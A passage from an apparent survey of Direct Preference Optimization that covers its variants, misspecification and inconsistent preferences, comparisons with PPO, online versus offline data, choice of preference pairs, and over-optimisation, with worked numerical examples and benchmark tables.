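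A second version, E-CPOC, does respond to the order. It requires the preferred response to lead by at least γ in log-probability and uses the offset

(β/τ) log(1 + exp(τ[γ − log π_ref(y_w | x) + log π_ref(y_l | x)]))

where τ controls how smoothly the offset switches on. For a pair that the reference model ranks correctly by a wide margin, the offset is close to zero and the loss is DPO's. For a badly ranked pair, it is close to β times the expression in square brackets. Substituting this into the loss cancels the reference model's log-ratio and leaves β times the policy's own log-ratio minus βγ. E-CPOC thus ignores the reference model on exactly those pairs where it would hold training back. Yang and colleagues have not yet tested it.

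They tested the first version on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.6%, compared with 25.9% for SimPO and 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard it scored 32.6%, compared with 30.0% for SimPO and 28.9% for DPO. The 90% interval for constrained preference optimization overlaps SimPO's and lies just above DPO's.

The differences were much larger when they deliberately damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. Starting from these models, DPO reached length-controlled win rates of 15.5% to 17.2%, while constrained preference optimization reached 24.3% to 27.6%. A poor reference model seems to hurt DPO more than it hurts a loss with an offset.

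Another comparison casts doubt on the explanation. Yang and colleagues ran DPO with every negative reference log-ratio replaced by zero, which makes the condition in their theorem true for all pairs. If violations of that condition were the main problem, this change should have produced most of the benefit. Its win rate was 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for constrained preference optimization under the same judge. They take this as evidence for their adaptive offset, but it is equally good evidence that the method's advantage comes from something other than satisfying the condition.

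### A model with too little freedom

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, examine what happens when the network can't produce the policy that DPO's derivation calls for. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. Here, no setting gives implicit rewards that agree with the true ones.

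Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO finds the implicit rewards, among those the network can express, whose predicted preferences have the smallest KL divergence from the true preferences, with each pair weighted by how often the dataset compares it. The weights don't matter if the network can express the true reward, because the same policy fits every pair. Otherwise, the result depends on which pairs people happened to compare.

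Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ, which sets the logits to θ, −θ and 0, so increasing θ makes response 1 more probable and response 2 less probable. The reference model has θ = 0 and gives each response a probability of one third, so its expected reward is 2. Almost all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3.

The true reward gap between those two is 2 − 1 = 1, and the policy's implicit reward gap is βθ. At β = 10, DPO matches them by setting θ = 0.1. The three probabilities become 0.367, 0.301 and 0.332, and the expected reward is

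2 × 0.367 + 3 × 0.301 + 1 × 0.332 ≈ 1.97

Response 2, the best of the three, has become the least probable, even though the DPO loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.582, the lowest value possible for these comparisons. The policy has only one parameter, so it can't raise the probability of response 1 relative to response 3 without also lowering the probability of response 2. At β = 1 the policy moves further, and the expected reward drops to 1.85.

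Other mixtures of comparisons give different policies, even though the rewards and the number of parameters are the same.

| Pairs in the data (β = 10) | θ | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 |
| Almost only 1 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.367 | 0.301 | 0.332 | 1.97 |
| Almost only 1 and 2 | −0.05 | 0.317 | 0.350 | 0.333 | 2.02 |
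| Almost only 2 and 3 | −0.20 | 0.269 | 0.402 | 0.329 | 2.07 |
| All three equally | −0.04 | 0.319 | 0.348 | 0.333 | 2.01 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.05 | 0.316 | 0.351 | 0.333 | 2.02 |

Comparing mainly responses 2 and 3 produces the policy with the highest expected reward. But on the RLHF objective, which subtracts a KL penalty, that policy scores 1.94, below the reference model's 2.

RLHF with an accurate reward can't lower the expected reward below the reference model's, however few parameters the policy has. The reference model is one of the policies RLHF could produce, and its KL penalty is zero, so the best policy must have at least as high an expected reward. In practice, RLHF has to learn the reward from the same comparisons, and would need enough of them involving response 2 to identify that response as the best.

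Gopalan and colleagues stress that the failure can occur without noise, scarce data or poor optimisation. It also differs from likelihood displacement, because the policy here minimises the loss, and the better response loses probability while a worse one gains it. However, the example is deliberately tiny. A language model has billions of parameters, far more than there are pairs in a typical dataset, and may be able to fit nearly all its training pairs. Misspecification would then mainly affect how the model treats responses that nobody compared.

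### AuxDPO

To correct the problem, Gopalan and colleagues give every response in the dataset an extra trainable number, δ, which is added to its implicit reward. Their method, AuxDPO, minimises

−log σ(βh + δ_w − δ_l) + λ × penalty

averaged over the pairs. The extra numbers absorb the part of the true reward that the policy can't express, so that the policy's own parameters don't have to. Without the penalty, they could explain all the preferences and leave the policy unchanged. The penalty therefore multiplies each response's δ by the gradient of its log-probability under the reference model, averages the results over the dataset and takes the squared length of the resulting vector. When that vector is zero, adding the δ values to the rewards would not change the direction in which RLHF first moves the policy.

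In the three-response example, a small change in θ moves probability between responses 1 and 2 and hardly affects response 3. Adding the same amount to the rewards of responses 1 and 2 gives RLHF no reason to change θ, so the constraint is that their δ values must be equal. The true rewards then split into two parts:

(2, 3, 1) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (2.5, 2.5, 1)

The second part satisfies the constraint, and the extra numbers can supply it. The first part is very close to the implicit reward at θ = −0.05, which is almost exactly the RLHF solution. This split fits all three comparisons at once, so their relative frequencies no longer matter.

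Some comparisons must still involve response 2, because if the data compared only responses 1 and 3, any θ could fit them with a suitable difference in δ. The few comparisons with response 2 therefore determine θ, and with limited data the estimate would be noisy.

The constraint is also hard to apply to large models. A batch has far fewer responses than the model has parameters, so the responses' gradients are likely to be linearly independent. In that case, the penalty is zero only when every δ is zero, which reduces AuxDPO to DPO. Gopalan and colleagues therefore relax the constraint within each batch and force the δ values above a minimum size. This departs from the theory, and some of AuxDPO's benefit may come simply from the δ values compensating for pairs that are hard to fit.

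They trained three models, with 0.6, 1 and 8 billion parameters, either on UltraFeedback or on part of the benchmark used for testing. The first set of tests measured ranking accuracy on RewardBench 2, a collection of preferred and rejected responses, and on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam where the correct option served as the preferred response. AuxDPO improved accuracy more than DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data. With Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback, DPO raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 14% relative to the starting model, and AuxDPO raised it by 32%. IPO beat AuxDPO in at least one combination, the 1-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro.

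A second test scored the answers that Llama 3.1 8B actually wrote on MMLU-Pro:

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPO-Positive | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

If limited freedom is the cause, AuxDPO should help most when few parameters can change. Gopalan and colleagues varied the share of the network they trained and repeated each run with 20 random seeds. AuxDPO had a clear advantage when they trained only the last layer or a small set of added weights. But its advantage is also large in the table, where they trained all the parameters, and limited freedom is a harder way to explain that result.

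### Preferences that no score can represent

A network with unlimited capacity would still face a limit if people's preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) separates this limit from the one that Gopalan and colleagues study. DPO represents each preference as a difference between two scores, and such differences always cancel around a triangle:

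(s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) = 0

Suppose 70% of judges prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. Each preference has log-odds of log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.847, so the three sum to 2.54, whereas differences between the responses' scores would sum to 0. If the dataset compares the three pairs equally often, the best logistic fit gives all three responses the same score. DPO then predicts a 50% preference for every pair and leaves the ratios between the responses' probabilities the same as in the reference model. The loss on each pair is 0.693, while a model that predicted each pair separately could reach 0.611.

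Preferences can break the rule without forming a cycle. Suppose 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 95% prefer B to C. Majorities then rank A first, B second and C third. But the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A are 0.41, 2.94 and −0.41, which sum to 2.94, further from zero than in the cycle.

When a dataset compares all pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores rank the responses by total wins. B's total is 0.40 + 0.95 = 1.35, and A's is 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20. The fitted scores therefore place B above A and predict that 44% of judges prefer A to B, when 60% do. DPO would lower the ratio of A to B even with perfect data, perfect optimisation and an unlimited network.

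The paper measures such inconsistency with triangle-curl. To calculate it, one independently draws three responses, A, B and C, to the same prompt and adds the log-odds that A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. One then squares the sum, so that positive and negative sums don't cancel, and averages over many draws. Triangle-curl is zero exactly when the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model.

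The paper proves that, for a sufficiently flexible network, the lowest loss DPO can achieve exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl. In the 70% cycle, if all three responses are equally likely, three independent draws are all different with probability 2/9, and the sum is zero for any other draw. The triangle-curl is then 2/9 × 2.54² = 1.44, which gives a bound of 0.060. The true excess is 0.055, counting the third of pairs in which both draws are the same response, so the bound is quite tight.

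The excess also has a lower bound of δ²/6 times the triangle-curl if the true and predicted preference probabilities all stay between some positive δ and 1 − δ. In the cycle, with δ just under 0.3, the bound is about 0.022. A larger network can't reduce the excess below this value. For finite datasets, the paper adds an estimation error, which can grow with the size of the network.

### Contextual preference accuracy

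The same paper connects the loss to contextual preference accuracy, its formal version of reward accuracy. Each judge's vote counts separately, and leaving the probability ratio between the two responses unchanged counts as half correct. If 75% of judges prefer A to B, the best possible score on that pair is 75%, because the other 25% prefer B. A policy that raises the ratio of A's probability to B's from 0.5 to 0.9 gets this maximum, even though it still ranks B above A.

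The paper shows that the shortfall from the best possible contextual preference accuracy is at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss. If the loss is 0.01 above its minimum, the shortfall is at most 14 percentage points. This bound follows from standard theory of the logistic loss, and the paper doesn't claim it as new. The bound doesn't guarantee anything about ranking accuracy, since a policy can have perfect contextual preference accuracy and still favour most of the rejected responses.

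When the preferences are inconsistent, minimising the loss may not give the highest contextual preference accuracy that scores can achieve. In the 70% cycle, the three-way tie has an accuracy of 50% on pairs of different responses. Scores that put A above B and B above C would have accuracies of 70%, 70% and 30% on the three pairs, an average of 57%. The logistic loss is still lowest at the tie, because ranking the third pair wrongly adds more loss than ranking the other two correctly removes.

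### Disagreement among annotators

Inconsistent totals don't require inconsistent people. The figures of 60%, 60% and 95% could come from three groups, each with a consistent order:

| Share of annotators | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| 55% | A, B, C |
| 5% | A, C, B |
| 40% | B, C, A |

Cycles can also arise this way. If a third of annotators prefer the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C and two thirds C to A. The three majorities can't all exceed two thirds if every annotator has a consistent order, because each annotator then agrees with at most two of the three preferences. A cycle with three 70% majorities would therefore require some annotators whose own choices are circular.

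Pooled preferences can fail to fit the Bradley–Terry model even when each group's preferences fit it. Suppose half the annotators have scores of 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other half are indifferent. Pooled together, they prefer A to B 69% of the time and B to C 69% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model adds the log-odds of these two preferences, so it predicts that they prefer A to C 83% of the time. The actual figure is only 74%, because pooling averages the two groups' probabilities.

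*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* cites two related analyses from 2026. It reports that Jing Dong and colleagues trace part of the excess loss to cycles in pooled preferences, and that Paul Gölz and colleagues measure how much is lost when a single policy has to serve groups with different Bradley–Terry scores.

The size of triangle-curl in real preference data is still unknown, and the paper leaves finding a practical way to estimate it to future work. Measuring it directly requires at least three responses to the same prompt, comparisons of all three pairs, and enough judges to estimate each preference probability. Most datasets don't provide all of this.

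## From pairwise training to the text the model writes

A language model almost never writes the exact responses in its preference data. The 100-token response in the earlier calculation had a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. If training made that response 10,000 times as probable, the model would still produce it only about once in 500,000 attempts. To improve the text that users see, preference training must therefore also raise the probability of other good responses, which no judge has compared.

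As the four-response example showed, a policy can fit the comparison of A and B perfectly and still write the bad response D 99% of the time. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is possible whenever some responses are missing from the data. In a real network the shared weights determine where the probability goes, so developers have to sample text from the trained model and judge it.

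### The first experiments with DPO

Rafailov and colleagues ran such tests on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They compared DPO mainly with proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the usual algorithm for the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF. PPO limits how much each update can change a token's probability.

In the film-review task, the classifier that labelled the pairs also scored the results, so the true reward was known. The researchers trained PPO with four different KL targets and DPO with four values of β, and measured reward and KL divergence every 100 steps. DPO achieved higher reward at every KL divergence, even against a version of PPO that optimised the classifier's score directly. That version did not rely on a learned reward model, and in theory its best policy is the same as DPO's. The gap must therefore come from how well each algorithm optimised,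 so it is little evidence of how they would compare on tasks where the reward itself is hard to learn.

GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by people. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J model, while DPO's was much steadier. Rafailov and colleagues had barely tuned β, so DPO might have done better with more tuning.

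However, the choice of judge matters as much as a four-point gap. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. When GPT-4 was the judge, which method won depended on the prompt. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 54% of the time when its prompt asked for a concise summary, but only 47% of the time when the prompt asked just which summary covered the important points better. Rafailov and colleagues used the "concise" prompt for their main results because it brought GPT-4's judgments closer to people's.

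The same two models then summarised news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. At temperature 0, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's did 26% of the time. At temperature 0.25, the rates were 31% and 23%. PPO had seen more prompts than DPO because it had also trained on unlabelled Reddit posts. The result is good evidence that DPO's effect carries over to texts unlike its training pairs, although both tasks are summarisation.

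The dialogue experiment did not really test DPO against PPO. The researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat Pythia 2.8B, a model with no preference training, so they compared DPO with a method that samples 128 responses and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. DPO did about as well or better, using a small fraction of the compute per answer.

### Why PPO won the comparisons of 2024

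Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* how much PPO's performance depends on its implementation. They trained Code Llama 34B on the APPS programming problems. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts, and basic PPO reduced this to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages, which measure how much better a response did than expected, brought it back to 38.1%. Larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%.

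With these improvements, PPO did better than DPO on most measures. "Iterative DPO" in the table repeatedly samples new responses from the latest model, labels them and trains again. The first three columns show results for Llama 2 7B and the last shows results for Code Llama 34B. Helpfulness is measured relative to a publicly released model, and the dialogue score comes from a reward model that was not used in training.

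| Method | Safe responses | Helpfulness | Dialogue score | Contest problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.1% | −2.12 | 0.532 | 15.2% |
| DPO | 95.8% | −2.86 | 0.611 | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 99.9% | −2.96 | 0.678 | 3.2% |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 | 0.718 | 22.4% |

The dialogue gap is modest. When GPT-4 compared the answers directly, PPO won 42%, DPO won 30% and the rest were ties. The programming result is much more extreme, with DPO scoring zero. After one pass through the data, the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code. The training pairs were correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, which the model had not written itself and which may have shared much of their text. Likelihood displacement or unsuitable settings could explain this failure, so the score is weak evidence about how DPO would perform on code after careful tuning.

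*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found a smaller difference when both algorithms used the same preference data and starting models. PPO did better than DPO on average with every dataset. It led by 1.3 points in reasoning, 2.9 in coding and 2.3 in safety, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. The two were about equal in overall instruction following, although PPO scored 3.4 points higher on AlpacaEval 2.

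Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's weakness to the mismatch between its training pairs and the text that the model writes. They prove that every policy PPO can reach from a fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach some of the policies that minimise it. The proof uses a response to which the reference model gives zero probability, which is impossible for a softmax, but they also tested the idea with small networks. In one case, DPO raised the probability of a response outside its training data from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO can correct this drift because it samples the response, scores it and applies the KL penalty to it.

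In their safety experiments, the mismatch explains most of the gap in safety but little of the gap in helpfulness. When DPO started from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, the trained model gave safe responses 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning the starting model on safe responses from the preference dataset before DPO raised this to 71.8%, and two rounds of iterative DPO raised it to 99.7%. But helpfulness hardly improved over four rounds and stayed far below PPO's.

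Rafailov and colleagues had attributed DPO's earlier lead to noise in PPO's updates. If all responses to one prompt score between 100 and 102, an update that uses the raw scores pushes every sampled response up by nearly the same amount, which makes the useful difference of 2 hard to detect. PPO therefore needs to subtract an estimate of the typical score, which is difficult to learn. DPO doesn't need this estimate, because anything that depends only on the prompt cancels between the two responses. The two explanations are compatible, because DPO's training signal is less noisy but covers a narrower range of text than PPO's.

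### Offline, semi-online and online training

The comparisons with PPO changed both the loss and the freshness of the data. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* by training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the same DPO loss on responses written by more or less recent versions of the model. In the offline runs, the starting model wrote all the responses before training began. In the online runs, the current model wrote new ones for every update. In the semi-online runs, the model that wrote the responses received the current weights every 5, 10 or 100 updates.

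They also trained the model with GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. Training makes responses that score above the average more probable and those below it less probable. GRPO uses this average as its estimate of the typical score, whereas PPO has to learn that estimate.

For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each pair contained a random correct solution and a random incorrect one. In a separate experiment with prompts from ChatGPT users, a reward model scored the responses, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring formed a pair. The table gives accuracy on Math500 after the mathematics training, and GPT-4o's judgments on the two instruction benchmarks after training on the user prompts.

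| Method | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4% | 38.2% |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% | 54.3% |

In mathematics, refreshing the responses only once every 100 updates scored 58.9%, as good as online training. Online DPO and GRPO also performed similarly, and which one scored higher could depend on the judge. On Arena-Hard, GRPO led by 54.3% to 50.4% with GPT-4o as the judge, but online DPO led by 60.1% to 55.0% with an older version of GPT-4.

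The offline pairs in this experiment came from the model itself, so they were on-policy when training began. They became stale because the model changed. After several hundred updates, it was making different mistakes from those in the pairs, but training kept lowering the probability of responses the model had already stopped writing.

A shortage of data may explain part of the offline disadvantage. The instruction experiment had only 1,000 prompts, so a run of 1,500 updates repeated them about 47 times. The offline runs trained on the same pair for a prompt on every pass, while the online runs trained on a new pair each time, with a new judgment from the reward model. In mathematics, where prompts were plentiful, offline DPO achieved a little more than half of the online gain.

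Lanchantin and colleagues tested only one model, but their results suggest that fresh responses account for much of the advantage that earlier work credited to reinforcement learning. Iterative DPO may have trailed PPO in 2024 partly because it refreshed its data only a few times. Semi-online training also lets many machines write responses in parallel without waiting for each update, because the weights are copied to them only periodically.

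Adding an imitation term on the preferred response to the loss did not help. The researchers say this is because the response's log-probability hadn't fallen much to begin with. Pairing every correct solution with every incorrect one did not help either, nor did adding the GRPO loss to the DPO loss.

### Whether the pairs should come from the model itself

*AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) changed the source of the pairs but kept the loss and the number of pairs the same. Mistral 7B Instruct was trained on 60,000 pairs, first with the responses stored in UltraFeedback and then with its own responses. PairRM is a model that ranks responses. The two win rates are from AlpacaEval 2, one with the correction for length and one without.

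| Responses | Ranked by | Corrected win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 20.4% | 16.5% | 1,664 |
| UltraFeedback | PairRM | 20.8% | 16.4% | 1,623 |
| Model's own | PairRM | 23.7% | 25.2% | 2,198 |
| Model's own, to new prompts it wrote | PairRM | 26.0% | 28.2% | 2,130 |

Changing the ranker had almost no effect, so the improvement in the third row comes from the responses. The raw win rate rose by 8.8 points, but the length-corrected win rate rose by only 2.9, because the model had learned to write answers that were a third longer.

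In 2024, developers drew the same lesson about the source of the data, but they later partly reversed it. Lambert, who led the Tülu 3 report, writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the project found that some of the responses should come from the model being trained and the rest from other models. The loss then acts on the kind of text that the model generates. In 2025, the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 instead followed delta learning, the theory that the difference between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them. They took the preferred responses from a large Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from a small Qwen 3 model.

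The gradient suggests why delta learning can work. It is the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, so whatever the responses have in common tends to cancel. Two models from one family probably format and phrase their responses in similar ways, so what remains is largely the difference between a strong model and a weak one. If a human expert had written the preferred response and a small model the rejected one, their differences in style would remain too.

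### The quality of the preferred response and the size of the contrast

Kim and colleagues derive a rule for how one training step changes a response. The change is proportional to the response's true chance of winning a comparison minus the chance calculated from the policy's implicit rewards, with both averaged over the responses it is compared with in the data. The change is also larger for responses that appear more often.

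Suppose that in the four-response example, half of A's comparisons are against B, and A wins 75% of them. The other half are against C, which is as good as A, and A wins 50% of those. A's true chance of winning is then 62.5% overall. At the start of DPO all implicit rewards are equal, so the implied chance is 50% and training pushes A's probability up. If the policy later implies a chance of 70%, training pushes A's probability down, even though judges still choose A more often than not.

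When every response has its own logit, the rule holds exactly for the logits but only approximately for the probabilities, because probabilities must sum to one. Kim and colleagues state the rule for probabilities and conclude that a response outside the data keeps its probability. But in the earlier calculation with separate logits, C and D each gained about 2% without appearing in any comparison. Shared weights cause much larger departures from the rule. When the researchers trained a language model on one pair, a response similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more probable. When they trained on many pairs at once, many preferred responses became less probable.

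The rule implies that better preferred responses give a stronger signal, since they have a higher true chance of winning. To test this, Kim and colleagues trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B on UltraFeedback, then replaced the preferred responses with the best of several samples from that model. The policy trained on the new responses beat the first policy in 52.7% of comparisons. Another round, with samples from the improved policy, produced a model that beat the first policy in 58.6%. This last model had also had more training than the others, so better responses may not explain all of its improvement.

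A large contrast between the two responses does not always help. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled 200 responses to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. They selected seven responses per prompt: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, the one nearest the mean, and those nearest to one and two standard deviations above and below it. These seven form 21 kinds of pair, and the researchers trained four models with DPO on each kind.

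The most reliable choice paired a response two standard deviations above the mean reward with one two standard deviations below it. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, this gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about 3 points more than the usual practice of pairing the best sample with the worst. When the rejected response was one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was 34.6%. DPO treats the reward model's ranking as certain however close the two scores are, so it pushes apart the probabilities of responses that hardly differ in quality.

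Pairing the best of 200 responses with the worst produced the lowest training loss but not the best answers. Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting. The worst of 200 may also be a kind of failure the model rarely produces, so learning to avoid it changes ordinary answers little. Xiao and colleagues propose pairing the best of all the samples with the worst of only five. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean, but if scores are normally distributed, it averages only about 1.2 below. These results all come from AlpacaEval 2, so the best pairing for mathematics or code could be different.

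The prompts in the dataset matter as well as the responses. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop models from abandoning correct answers when a prompt contains a misleading hint. They collected cases where a hint had caused an error and paired each wrong response with a correct one. They attached each pair to four versions of the prompt (with a misleading hint, a correct hint, irrelevant text and no added text) and trained with the ordinary DPO loss.

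Before training, misleading hints overturned 35.0% of Qwen3-4B's correct answers and 31.5% of Llama 3.2 3B's. After training, they overturned 16.3% and 20.6%, and accuracy didn't fall on any other version of the prompt. When the researchers trained Llama only on prompts with misleading hints, its accuracy collapsed on prompts with correct ones. Nothing in that dataset distinguished rejecting misleading hints from rejecting all hints. Each result comes from a single training seed.

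### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps improving the measure it uses while the quality of the text declines. In RLHF the measure is the reward model's score. DPO has no separate reward model, but quality showed the same rise and fall under all six losses that Tang and colleagues compared as the policy moved away from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues had noticed a slight decline late in their dialogue training and asked whether over-optimisation was the cause.

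Training on fresh responses does not prevent it, because a reward model usually labels them and training can exploit that model's errors. In Lanchantin and colleagues' instruction experiments, answers grew longer as online training went on because the reward model favoured length. The researchers compensated by dividing the reward by length when choosing which checkpoint to keep. In their mathematics experiments, solution length could instead collapse, and accuracy fell with it, if they never updated the reference model.

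Shen and colleagues found that repeated rounds of training raised performance but made the growth in length worse. They argue that a model's own responses are often so similar that the ranker's choice between them is unreliable, and that DPO then learns too much from doubtful labels. Their remedy multiplies the reference model's log-ratio by 1 + α:

−log σ(β[log-ratio of the policy − (1 + α) × log-ratio of the reference model])

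At the start of training, a pair's weight is σ(αβ × the reference model's log-ratio). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the weight is 0.73 when the reference model favours the preferred response by 20, and 0.27 when it favours the rejected one by 20. The method treats disagreement between the ranker and the reference model as a sign of a bad label. By contrast, the E-CPOC loss gives the most weight to pairs that the reference model ranks opposite to their labels. Which approach is better depends on whether the labels or the reference model's probabilities are wrong more often.

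Repeated training can also make a model's answers less varied. Kim and colleagues analyse a simple case in which responses are numbers, the policy is a normal distribution and the reward falls with the squared distance from the correct number. Each round uses the previous policy as its reference model. If the starting variance and β are both 1, the average error and the variance each shrink to 1/(1 + 2t) of their original size after t rounds, or about 5% after ten. Developers want this for a question with one correct answer, but an open-ended request has many good answers, and the policy would lose most of them.

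Lanchantin and colleagues saw a similar loss of variety in practice. On mathematics, the entropy of the model's next-token predictions fell sharply in every training regime except offline DPO. Offline DPO may be an exception only because they measured entropy on the training responses, which in the offline runs came from the original model. Entropy fell less on user prompts. Adding an entropy bonus did not reliably keep entropy stable.

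Another approach changes the penalty from which the loss is derived. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes chi-squared preference optimization, which aims to avoid over-optimisation by adding the chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence:

D = ½ [Σ_y π(y | x)² / π_ref(y | x) − 1]

The chi-squared divergence penalizes a policy much more severely than the KL divergence does for writing text to which the reference model assigns very low probability. In the earlier example of a policy that almost always writes gibberish, the KL divergence was about 114, while the chi-squared divergence would be about 5 × 10^49.

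Repeating DPO's derivation with the combined penalty changes the implicit reward from β log ρ to β(ρ + log ρ), where ρ is π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). Suppose the fitted reward of a gibberish response is too high by 10, and β is 0.1. Under the KL penalty alone, the best policy multiplies the response's probability by e^100, or about 10^43, relative to responses with correct scores. Under the combined penalty, the factor is only about 96 if the other responses keep their probabilities, so a response the reference model almost never writes would remain very rare.

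The new loss still depends only on the compared responses. In the four-response example at β = 1, the policy that writes D 99% of the time has ρ values of 0.015 for A and 0.005 for B. Their implicit rewards differ by 1.11, almost exactly the 1.10 that a three-to-one vote requires, so the loss on that pair is again nearly minimal. The loss can rule out this policy only if the data include comparisons with responses like D, which would eventually appear if both responses were sampled from the reference model.

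### Pairwise objectives in published training recipes

Developers mostly use these objectives for preference tuning, the stage that usually follows SFT. Zephyr popularised DPO in October 2023, several months after DPO was published, once people had found suitable data and learned that it needs surprisingly low learning rates. Tülu 3 used DPO in November 2024, and SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3 used it in 2025 with the pairs of strong and weak responses described above. Lambert does not report how much the preference stage improved any of these models, and without before-and-after measurements, their general quality can't be credited to DPO.

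He judges DPO and its variants to be "a hair behind" reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons, but still recommends that most practitioners start with them. They are simpler to run, so a team can try more versions of its data, and he considers the data and the starting model far more important than the choice of algorithm. He expects the balance to shift towards reinforcement learning, because developers of reasoning models already use it for most of their training and will need less additional work to use it for preference tuning too.
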